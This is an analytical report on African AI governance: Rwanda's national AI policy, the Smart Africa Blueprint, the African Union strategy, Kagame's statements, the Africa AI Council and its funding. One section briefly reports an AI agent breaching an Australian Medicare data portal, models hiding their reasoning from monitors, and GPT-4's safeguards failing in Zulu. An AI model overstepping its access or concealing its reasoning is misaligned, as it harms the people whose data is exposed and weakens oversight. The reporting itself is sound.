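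### How Rwanda's 2023 policy compares

Rwanda's cabinet approved a national AI policy in April 2023. The published summary, *The National AI Policy* (Ministry of ICT and Innovation, 2023), has six priority areas and 14 recommendations. They address most of the same topics as the Blueprint's five pillars.

| Blueprint pillar | Rwanda's matching plans | Main gap in the published summary |
|---|---|---|
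| Human capital | AI lessons in primary and secondary schools, teacher training, tax relief for employers who retrain staff | No measure specifically for women, whose skills the Blueprint wants to promote |
| From lab to market | Support for incubators, a fund to invest in AI start-ups, prototypes for five national projects | No clear gap |
| Networking | Visas for skilled foreigners, links with foreign universities, membership of international AI bodies | Little joint work with other African governments |
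| Infrastructure | Cloud computing, rules for sharing data, land for data centres | No measure on electricity, and a hub in Rwanda instead of a federated cloud |
| Regulation | Ethics guidelines, sandboxes, guidelines for buying AI | No test for when to pass a law |

The most important difference between Rwanda's plans and the Blueprint is in infrastructure. Rwanda wants to host a very large data centre for the whole continent, whereas the Blueprint proposes linking the data centres of many countries. The two plans are compatible if Rwanda's centre joins a shared platform, but other governments with similar ambitions may prefer to compete for the same customers.

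These matches do not show that the Blueprint influenced Rwanda. The summary does not cite it, and mentions Smart Africa only in a list of organisations to work with. Rwanda had also begun preparing its policy before the Blueprint came out. GIZ's AI programme, FAIR Forward, supported both documents, so similar advice may explain some of the overlap. And the pillars are so broad that almost any national AI strategy would match most of them.

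Rwanda's plan is much more specific about who will do what and when. It contains more than 70 activities, nearly all with a lead institution, spread over five fiscal years from 2023/24. The telecoms regulator, for example, is responsible for the ethics guidelines and must update them every three years. *Rwanda's AI Ambition Takes Shape as Cabinet Approves New Agency* (Nkurunziza, 2026) reports that the ICT minister, Paula Ingabire, said 70% of the policy was about skills. That is hard to reconcile with the summary, which lists only 21 activities under skills, less than a third of the total, though some of the others also involve training. Ingabire may have meant the budget, which the summary leaves out.

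The ministry planned to open a Responsible AI Office in the policy's first year to coordinate all this. In June 2026, three years after approving the policy, the cabinet approved a National AI Agency at a meeting chaired by Kagame. Nkurunziza reports that the government had not yet published the agency's structure or timetable, and it is unclear whether the agency will replace the office. UNDP's *Assessment of Rwanda's Potential in AI and Innovation* (2026) credits Rwanda with robust connectivity and progressive data rules. Those are good conditions for using AI, but they do not show how much of the plan Rwanda has carried out.

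### Where the Blueprint is weak

The Blueprint's main weakness is that it gives governments little help carrying out its advice. The continental roadmap has no budget or deadlines, and it does not name an organisation to build or run the federated cloud. Sedola and colleagues write that citizens "will see little impact without concrete actions", which is a fair criticism of their own roadmap. A guide for dozens of very different countries could not set a budget for each, but it could have estimated the cost of the shared platform.

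Some of the numbers were already old or wrong. The Blueprint cites a World Economic Forum forecast that automation would displace 75 million jobs by 2022 and that 133 million new ones would emerge. The forecast had little more than a year left to run when the Blueprint came out. It also covered the whole world and did not show how many of the jobs would be in Africa.

The Blueprint makes a worse error when it claims that governments buy $9 trillion of AI a year. The African Union puts global corporate investment in AI in 2020 at $67.9 billion, less than 1% of that amount. The $9 trillion probably refers to everything governments buy. This matters because the Blueprint uses the figure to argue that public procurement could "kick start the AI economy".

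The Blueprint's examples of AI in use are also uneven. Several of the strongest come from outside Africa, such as an Indian app that advised farmers when to sow and reportedly raised yields by 30%. The African examples include two Nigerian banks, but the Blueprint describes only their payment and account-opening apps, without explaining what AI has to do with them.

The Blueprint also predates ChatGPT and does not mention generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, so its treatment of disinformation, copyright and education is badly out of date. Its prediction of few traditional AI laws "over the next few years" was more accurate, although the European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act in 2024.

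### The African Union's 2024 strategy

The African Union's Executive Council adopted the Continental AI Strategy in Accra on 18–19 July 2024. It applies to all 55 member states, including those outside Smart Africa. The African Union lists the Blueprint among earlier initiatives, and Olivier Gakwaya, a Smart Africa project manager who had helped edit the Blueprint, contributed to the new strategy. UNESCO gave technical support for the strategy.

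Much of the advice in the two documents is similar. Both recommend better AI education, shared data, support for start-ups and regulatory sandboxes, and both put agriculture, health and education among the priority sectors. The African Union also wants countries to begin by applying their existing laws, including those on intellectual property and competition.

The strategy then goes further than the Blueprint. It recommends "risk-based" regulation, which usually means stricter rules for more dangerous uses, and independent national institutions that can enforce standards and offer redress. The women whom the bank turned down could complain to such an institution if their government had created one. Public registers would also list the AI systems in use and any incidents they had caused.

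The strategy also covers a wider range of risks, including data centres' energy and water use, deepfakes, election manipulation, cyberattacks and the loss of indigenous knowledge. On military AI, the African Union warns that a system could wrongly predict a conflict and lead each side to raise its defences in response to the other, making a real conflict more likely. To address such problems, it proposes an expert group on peace and security, a research centre on AI safety, and an annual conference.

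Misuse therefore gets serious attention, but loss of control still gets very little. The African Union wants its Commission to lead Africa's part in global debates on "existential risks", but does not define them or propose measures against them. The most relevant proposal is a regional ethics board that would review plans for new, large-scale AI systems with major effects on African societies. Companies outside Africa build most of the largest systems, so the board could probably review only a small share of them.

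The African Union did at least set a timetable, with governance and fundraising in 2025 and 2026, a review in 2027 and the main projects from 2028. Like Smart Africa, it depends on national governments to do most of the work. It postponed a detailed implementation plan and did not give a total cost for the strategy.

The African Union's strategy is now the main reference for governments. *Understanding Africa's AI Governance Landscape*, an article in the Gambian newspaper The Point, describes it as the "anchor AI document" for the continent, and the African Union asks its members to write national strategies in line with it. There does not seem to be any count of how many governments have used the strategy or the Blueprint. Governments can also use guides from the African Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD. It wrote a white paper that was meant to double as a policy template, according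 to IDRC's *Towards an Africa-wide strategy for artificial intelligence*, and followed it with a separate roadmap, *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI for Africa* (AUDA-NEPAD, 2025).

The Blueprint recommended a continental advisory council on AI ethics and joint regional investment funds, and Smart Africa has since worked on an Africa AI Council and an AI fund. But many national AI strategies in Africa lack funding. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) reviewed 20 African countries and found that more than half had published or drafted a national AI strategy, while only a fraction had attached budgets, laws or ways to monitor progress.

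## The Africa AI Council and Kagame's statements on AI

At the January 2017 board meeting in Addis Ababa, which he chaired, Kagame told members that Africa first had to catch up on universal broadband. He said it would then need "exponential technologies", by which he meant AI, robotics, drones, big data, blockchain and 3D printing, to make homes, offices, schools and cities "smart", according to Paul Kagame's website (2017).

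In April 2025 Kagame devoted a whole speech to AI at the first Global AI Summit on Africa, which Rwanda hosted in Kigali. He named three priorities for investment: digital infrastructure (including reliable electricity), a trained workforce, and faster continental integration. On integration, he applied his case for a single digital market to AI, arguing that differing national rules made it hard for entrepreneurs to expand. He ended by warning, apparently in response to earlier speakers, that if governments let AI play too large a part in their politics, some good might come of it, but there might also be "terrible things happening to us".

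### The Conakry speech of November 2025

AI was also the theme of the Conakry summit. Kagame's speech there is available in full on his website and is short enough to check claim by claim.

Kagame began by saying that success would depend partly on speed but also "on which problems we choose to apply it to". This is sensible, and close to the Blueprint's advice to look for local niches. Maxwell Gomera of the UN Development Programme had written after the Kigali summit that Africa sees AI's potential but struggles to get immediate benefits from it (Gomera (2025), *The Promise and Challenge of AI for Africa*). But Kagame named only broad sectors, such as healthcare, education and agriculture, and the hard choices are between problems within each sector. Rwanda's agriculture ministry, for example, has a chatbot, Tunga, that answers farmers' questions and passes the more complex ones to staff.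 Tunga can help farmers who do not know when to plant, but not those who know and cannot afford fertiliser, so somebody has to find out which problem is more common before paying for a solution.

Kagame's second claim was that AI should contribute 5% to Rwanda's GDP, but he gave no source or date. The nearest match is a study by the consultancy McKinsey and Rwanda's ICT ministry, which put the figure at 6%, or $589 million. allAfrica reported that this would follow an investment of $76.5 million in the national AI policy over five years. Ingabire, the ICT minister, said that the 6% assumed only basic uses of AI, such as early warnings for farmers, according to The New Times' *Experts say data science collaboration key to driving AI adoption in Africa*. Umunota's *AI expected to contribute 6% to Rwanda's GDP by 2030* (2026) reported that the ministry was still using 6% in June 2026, with 2030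 as the target year. Kagame may have rounded down or used an estimate that the government has not published.

The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the dollar figure. A sum of $589 million is 6% of an economy of about $9.8 billion, but Rwanda's GDP was already around $14 billion in 2023, according to World Bank data, which would make the sum about 4%. It is unclear whether the $589 million is extra output every year or a total for the whole period. Spread over five years, it would be about $118 million a year, less than 1% of GDP.

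The third claim, that underinvestment in infrastructure, skills and regulation is what slows Africa down, has better support. News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026) reports that Africa has less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity and that about 600 million Africans lack reliable electricity. In Rwanda, Ingabire put connectivity at 90% but said few people use it, which she linked to weak digital skills and the price of internet access.

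Kagame's solution was for governments and companies to work together. Governments have little to spend, because public debt across the continent averaged 66% of GDP in 2024 and more than 20 countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it. Private money has so far gone mostly to a few countries. In the first quarter of 2025, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt received over 83% of AI start-up funding.

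### Are the worries about AI unjustified?

Kagame's last claim is the most contentious. He said there was a lot of uncertainty about AI, especially over the future of work, privacy and safety, and that some of it was "completely unjustified" and some "just fear of the unknown". Read literally, this implies that none of the worries are justified.

He may not have meant it so strictly, given his warning in Kigali seven months earlier. His government's 2023 policy is also more cautious and describes the opportunities of AI as "inextricably connected with risks" (Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation). On work, Kagame said in Conakry that science and technology are "not here to replace anyone". Ingabire had earlier accepted that AI may displace some jobs but argued that it would create others of higher value.

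Evidence from 2026 counts against the claim about safety. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, October 2026). In June one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, November 2026). The UK AI Security Institute found that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, which makes them harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026). Kagame could not have known any of this in November 2025, and none of it was a catastrophe. But "fear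 of the unknown" does not describe documented failures and measured trends.

Kagame still has a good case that exclusion is the larger risk for Africa. African governments would not stop foreign companies from building advanced models by declining to use them. If such a model failed badly or helped a criminal, Africans would be exposed either way. Their governments can influence whether clinics, schools and farms get the benefits, which are lost for every year of delay. Google's *Africa's AI Opportunity* calls this "missed use" and ranks it as the greatest risk. Google has an obvious interest in saying so, since it sells AI and has a seat on the Africa AI Council, but the argument does not rely on Google's assessment.

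In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (2025), Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo expect the risks of advanced AI to be disproportionately severe in Africa. They point out that language models make more false claims in African languages and that their safeguards are easier to get around. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, gave advice on committing terrorism when asked in Zulu. The example suggests that exclusion and safety are partly the same problem, because developers who neglect African languages produce models that are less useful and less safe for their speakers.

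### The Africa AI Council

The Council was announced at a meeting in Rabat, Morocco, on 4 February 2025, and the alliance planned to present 15 members at the Kigali summit two months later, according to CIO Africa's *Africa AI Council Launches to Drive Continent's AI Innovation* (2025). The members were not presented there. Instead, ministers and officials at the summit signed a declaration that endorsed the Council and put it under the leadership of Smart Africa's Steering Committee. The committee also endorsed the Council at its 20th meeting and told the secretariat to consult member states and prepare an operating plan, CIO Africa reported. Nominations stayed open until 12 September, and the board formally established the Council in November.

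More than 400 people of 57 nationalities applied. Smart Africa, the African Union Commission and the ITU ran the selection, and allAfrica published the names:

- Seven ICT ministers, from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe.
- Four company executives, from Google, Microsoft, Orange Middle East and Africa, and the AI company InstaDeep.
- Four others: the Gates Foundation's director for Africa, the director of the Masakhane African Languages Hub, a data science professor at the University of Pretoria who also co-founded an AI start-up, and the editor of the Tunisian outlet Tunisie Haut Débit.

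Half of the independent members therefore work for companies with a commercial interest in the Council's advice. Smart Africa announced partnerships at the Conakry summit that involved Orange, Microsoft and Google, according to Biometric Update. The Kigali declaration promises an "Africa-first" approach when governments buy AI, so Google and Microsoft could lose contracts. These members' knowledge is useful to the Council, but the Council does not seem to have a public rule on when a member should step aside.

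Nobody on the Council represents a human rights organisation. According to Njaaga's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*, a separate body, the Africa Public Interest AI Council, plans to advise governments on public participation, data ownership and the risks of AI to democracy.

The Council's mandate is to give "strategic, actionable recommendations". iAfrica (2025) calls it an advisory body, and no published text lets it make rules, enforce them or spend money. Its best route to influence is probably the seven ministers, who can take its advice to their own cabinets.

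Six working groups do the Council's detailed work on infrastructure, talent, data, markets, investment and governance. Wiaterek and colleagues had urged the Council to set up a temporary group on AI safety and security that would lead to a permanent regional task force. None of the six is named for safety or security, but the governance group covers regulation, standards and ethics, so safety could fit there. The Kigali declaration also endorsed a scientific panel to study AI's risks and opportunities for Africa, which is closer to their proposal.

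The Council first met in person in March 2026, at the MWC telecoms trade fair in Barcelona. Didier Nkurikiyimfura, who heads Smart Africa's work on AI, spoke afterwards of progress on coordinated policy, training and partnerships (Wolfenden, 2026, *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting*). That account contains no specific decision. As of early December 2026, the Council does not seem to have published any recommendations.

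On 1 December 2026, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched the AI Leaders Collective to help the working groups. The two organisations had worked together for six years on a network in which African officials compare data policies. The Collective brings in officials, researchers, companies and other practitioners from Africa and elsewhere for short "sprints", each on one question from one of the groups. For example, if the governance group wanted to know how a regulator should test an AI system for hospitals, people who had tried it could explain what went wrong.

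This format is practical and avoids creating yet another forum. But Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026) notes that the announcement does not give dates for the first sprints or explain how the organisers will choose participants.

### The $60 billion AI fund

The Kigali declaration of 4 April 2025 states that a $60 billion Africa AI Fund "will be established" with public, private and philanthropic money. The fund would pay for computing infrastructure, African AI companies, training and research. The text in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 52 countries, the African Union and Smart Africa as signatories.

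People close to the project have described the $60 billion in different ways. One of the summit's organisers spoke of "ambitions to raise" it, according to The New Times' *What the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence means*. *TechHubChronicles* (2025), from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, calls it a "pledge". In Conakry, Kagame praised Smart Africa for "structuring" the fund, which suggests that it was still being designed. "Ambition" is the most accurate of these terms, because a pledge requires someone to have promised the money.

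No contributor appears to have made such a promise in public. In May 2025 a Senegalese official said to expect nothing concrete before the next African Union summit, while a Moroccan representative took some comfort from the fact that the fund at least had a price. News Ghana reported in January 2026 that there was still no funding formula or timetable. (The same article wrongly treats the Council's membership as undecided, two months after Smart Africa had named the members.)

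| Scheme | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Africa AI Fund | $60 billion | Target from April 2025, with no contributions made public |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative of the African Development Bank and UNDP | $10 billion | Moving from launch to delivery in October 2026 |
| Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund | $10 billion | Proposal from November 2026 |
| Rwanda AI Scaling Hub | $17.5 million | Gates Foundation backing, for Rwanda only |

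If the 52 governments split the $60 billion equally, each would owe about $1.15 billion. Rwanda's share would be nearly twice what its ICT ministry expects AI to add to the economy. Most of the money would therefore have to come from investors and donors, who now have other African schemes to choose from. One is the AI 10 Billion Initiative from the African Development Bank and UNDP (Whitehead (2026), in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Initiative From Launch to Delivery*). The other is a fund that Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the bank, has proposed to anchor a wider $50 billion effort (Whitehead (2026), in *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*).

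Smart Africa would also need to show that it can handle such sums. By January 2017 it had raised about $1.6 million for its secretariat, roughly half of it from Rwanda's government, and just over $1.1 million for scholarships. The clearest commitment so far is to a national project, the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, which works on health, education and agriculture. The Gates Foundation has raised its backing for the hub to $17.5 million (The New Times, *Key projects as Rwanda's AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn*, 2025), about 0.03% of $60 billion.

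### Kagame at the AI for Good Global Commission

In July 2026, Kagame was appointed co-chair of the ITU's AI for Good Global Commission, which gave him a role in AI beyond Africa. The commission aims to strengthen trust in AI, widen access to it and spread its benefits. Its 44 founding members include the presidents of Estonia and Iceland, the head of the World Trade Organization, the chief executives of Nvidia and Amazon, and senior executives of Microsoft and Google, according to allAfrica.

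Kagame seems to have been given the post more for his earlier work for the ITU than for his role in Smart Africa. He has co-chaired the Broadband Commission since the ITU and UNESCO set it up in 2010. The AI for Good Global Commission's profile of him, *H.E. President Paul Kagame*, mentions that role but not the alliance. According to KT Press' *'I Thought I Needed a Break'*, he said at the launch in Geneva, "I thought I needed to take a break," and then called the new job "a very good task".

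At the launch, Kagame mainly argued that neither governments nor companies could deliver the benefits of AI alone. According to allAfrica, he presented the Broadband Commission as a model because every continent had become better connected during its 16 years. That is weak evidence of the commission's influence, since falling prices and private investment would have connected many people anyway. The ITU estimates that about 2.2 billion people are still offline.

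The two co-chairs also described the commission differently. Marc Benioff said it was not a regulatory or rule-making body and called it "a conversation." Kagame said the objective "isn't just to have a conversation" and that members had to turn whatever they agreed into practical results. Without rule-making powers, the commission can only produce such results if its members act on their own promises. Governments had a separate forum in Geneva that week, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which UN member states had mandated and which was open to every country, according to ITU (2026).

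In his speech to the wider summit, Kagame said that connectivity had always been the top priority but that "now, we have to pivot" to AI. He again named three priorities, keeping infrastructure and skills but replacing continental integration with accountability, and he called for AI governance that builds "trust and transparency". He also acknowledged that "there are many answers we still don't have" about AI, a more careful position than the one he took in Conakry.

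### Rwanda's record on surveillance and online speech

One objection to the call for accountability is that rights groups accuse Kagame's own government of spying on critics and jailing people for what they post online. If true, these accusations would make Rwanda a poor example for other countries on privacy and transparency.

The surveillance charge rests mainly on a leaked list of phone numbers. In July 2021 Amnesty International reported in *Rwandan authorities chose thousands of activists, journalists and politicians to target with NSO spyware* that Rwanda had selected more than 3,500 numbers as possible targets for Pegasus, a program that can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. A number on the list does not prove that anyone hacked the phone, and NSO Group, which makes Pegasus, does not name its clients. Amnesty's laboratory found stronger evidence on the phone of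 Carine Kanimba, which had traces of Pegasus. Her father, the government critic Paul Rusesabagina, was then on trial in Kigali.

*Rwanda: Wave of Free Speech Prosecutions* (Human Rights Watch, 2022) describes a series of court cases against YouTube commentators and journalists. One commentator, Yvonne Idamange, received 15 years in prison, and the journalist Dieudonné Niyonsenga received seven. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, classed Rwanda's internet as "Not Free" in *Freedom on the Net 2024*.

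The government rejects these accusations. Vincent Biruta, then foreign minister, said in 2021 that Rwanda did not use Pegasus and lacked the technical capability to do so, and he called the reports part of a campaign to damage the country's relations with others. Kagame had said in 2019 that the technology was too expensive and that Rwanda relied on human intelligence. The government defends its limits on speech as protection against the kind of incitement that preceded the 1994 genocide against the Tutsi. That history is a serious reason to restrict calls for violence, but Human Rights Watch argues that the authorities also use the laws against ordinary criticism.

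Rwanda has also created some safeguards, including a 2021 data protection law and a new National AI Agency whose mandate covers ethics and safety. But the agency is unlikely to be a strong check on the presidency, because Kagame appoints its leaders. According to allAfrica, he named three of them in October 2026, including Olivier Twagirayezu, who had spent five years at Smart Africa.

None of the rights reports is about Smart Africa, and a government's treatment of its critics has little bearing on whether it gives good advice about data centres or school courses. The objection is much stronger where AI systems use personal data. In Geneva, Kagame cited Rwanda's Health Intelligence Centre as his example of good practice. The centre collects real-time data from across the health system and uses AI to predict outbreaks. Patients have good reason to want these predictions, but they also need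 to know who else in the government can see their records, which Kagame did not address in his speech.
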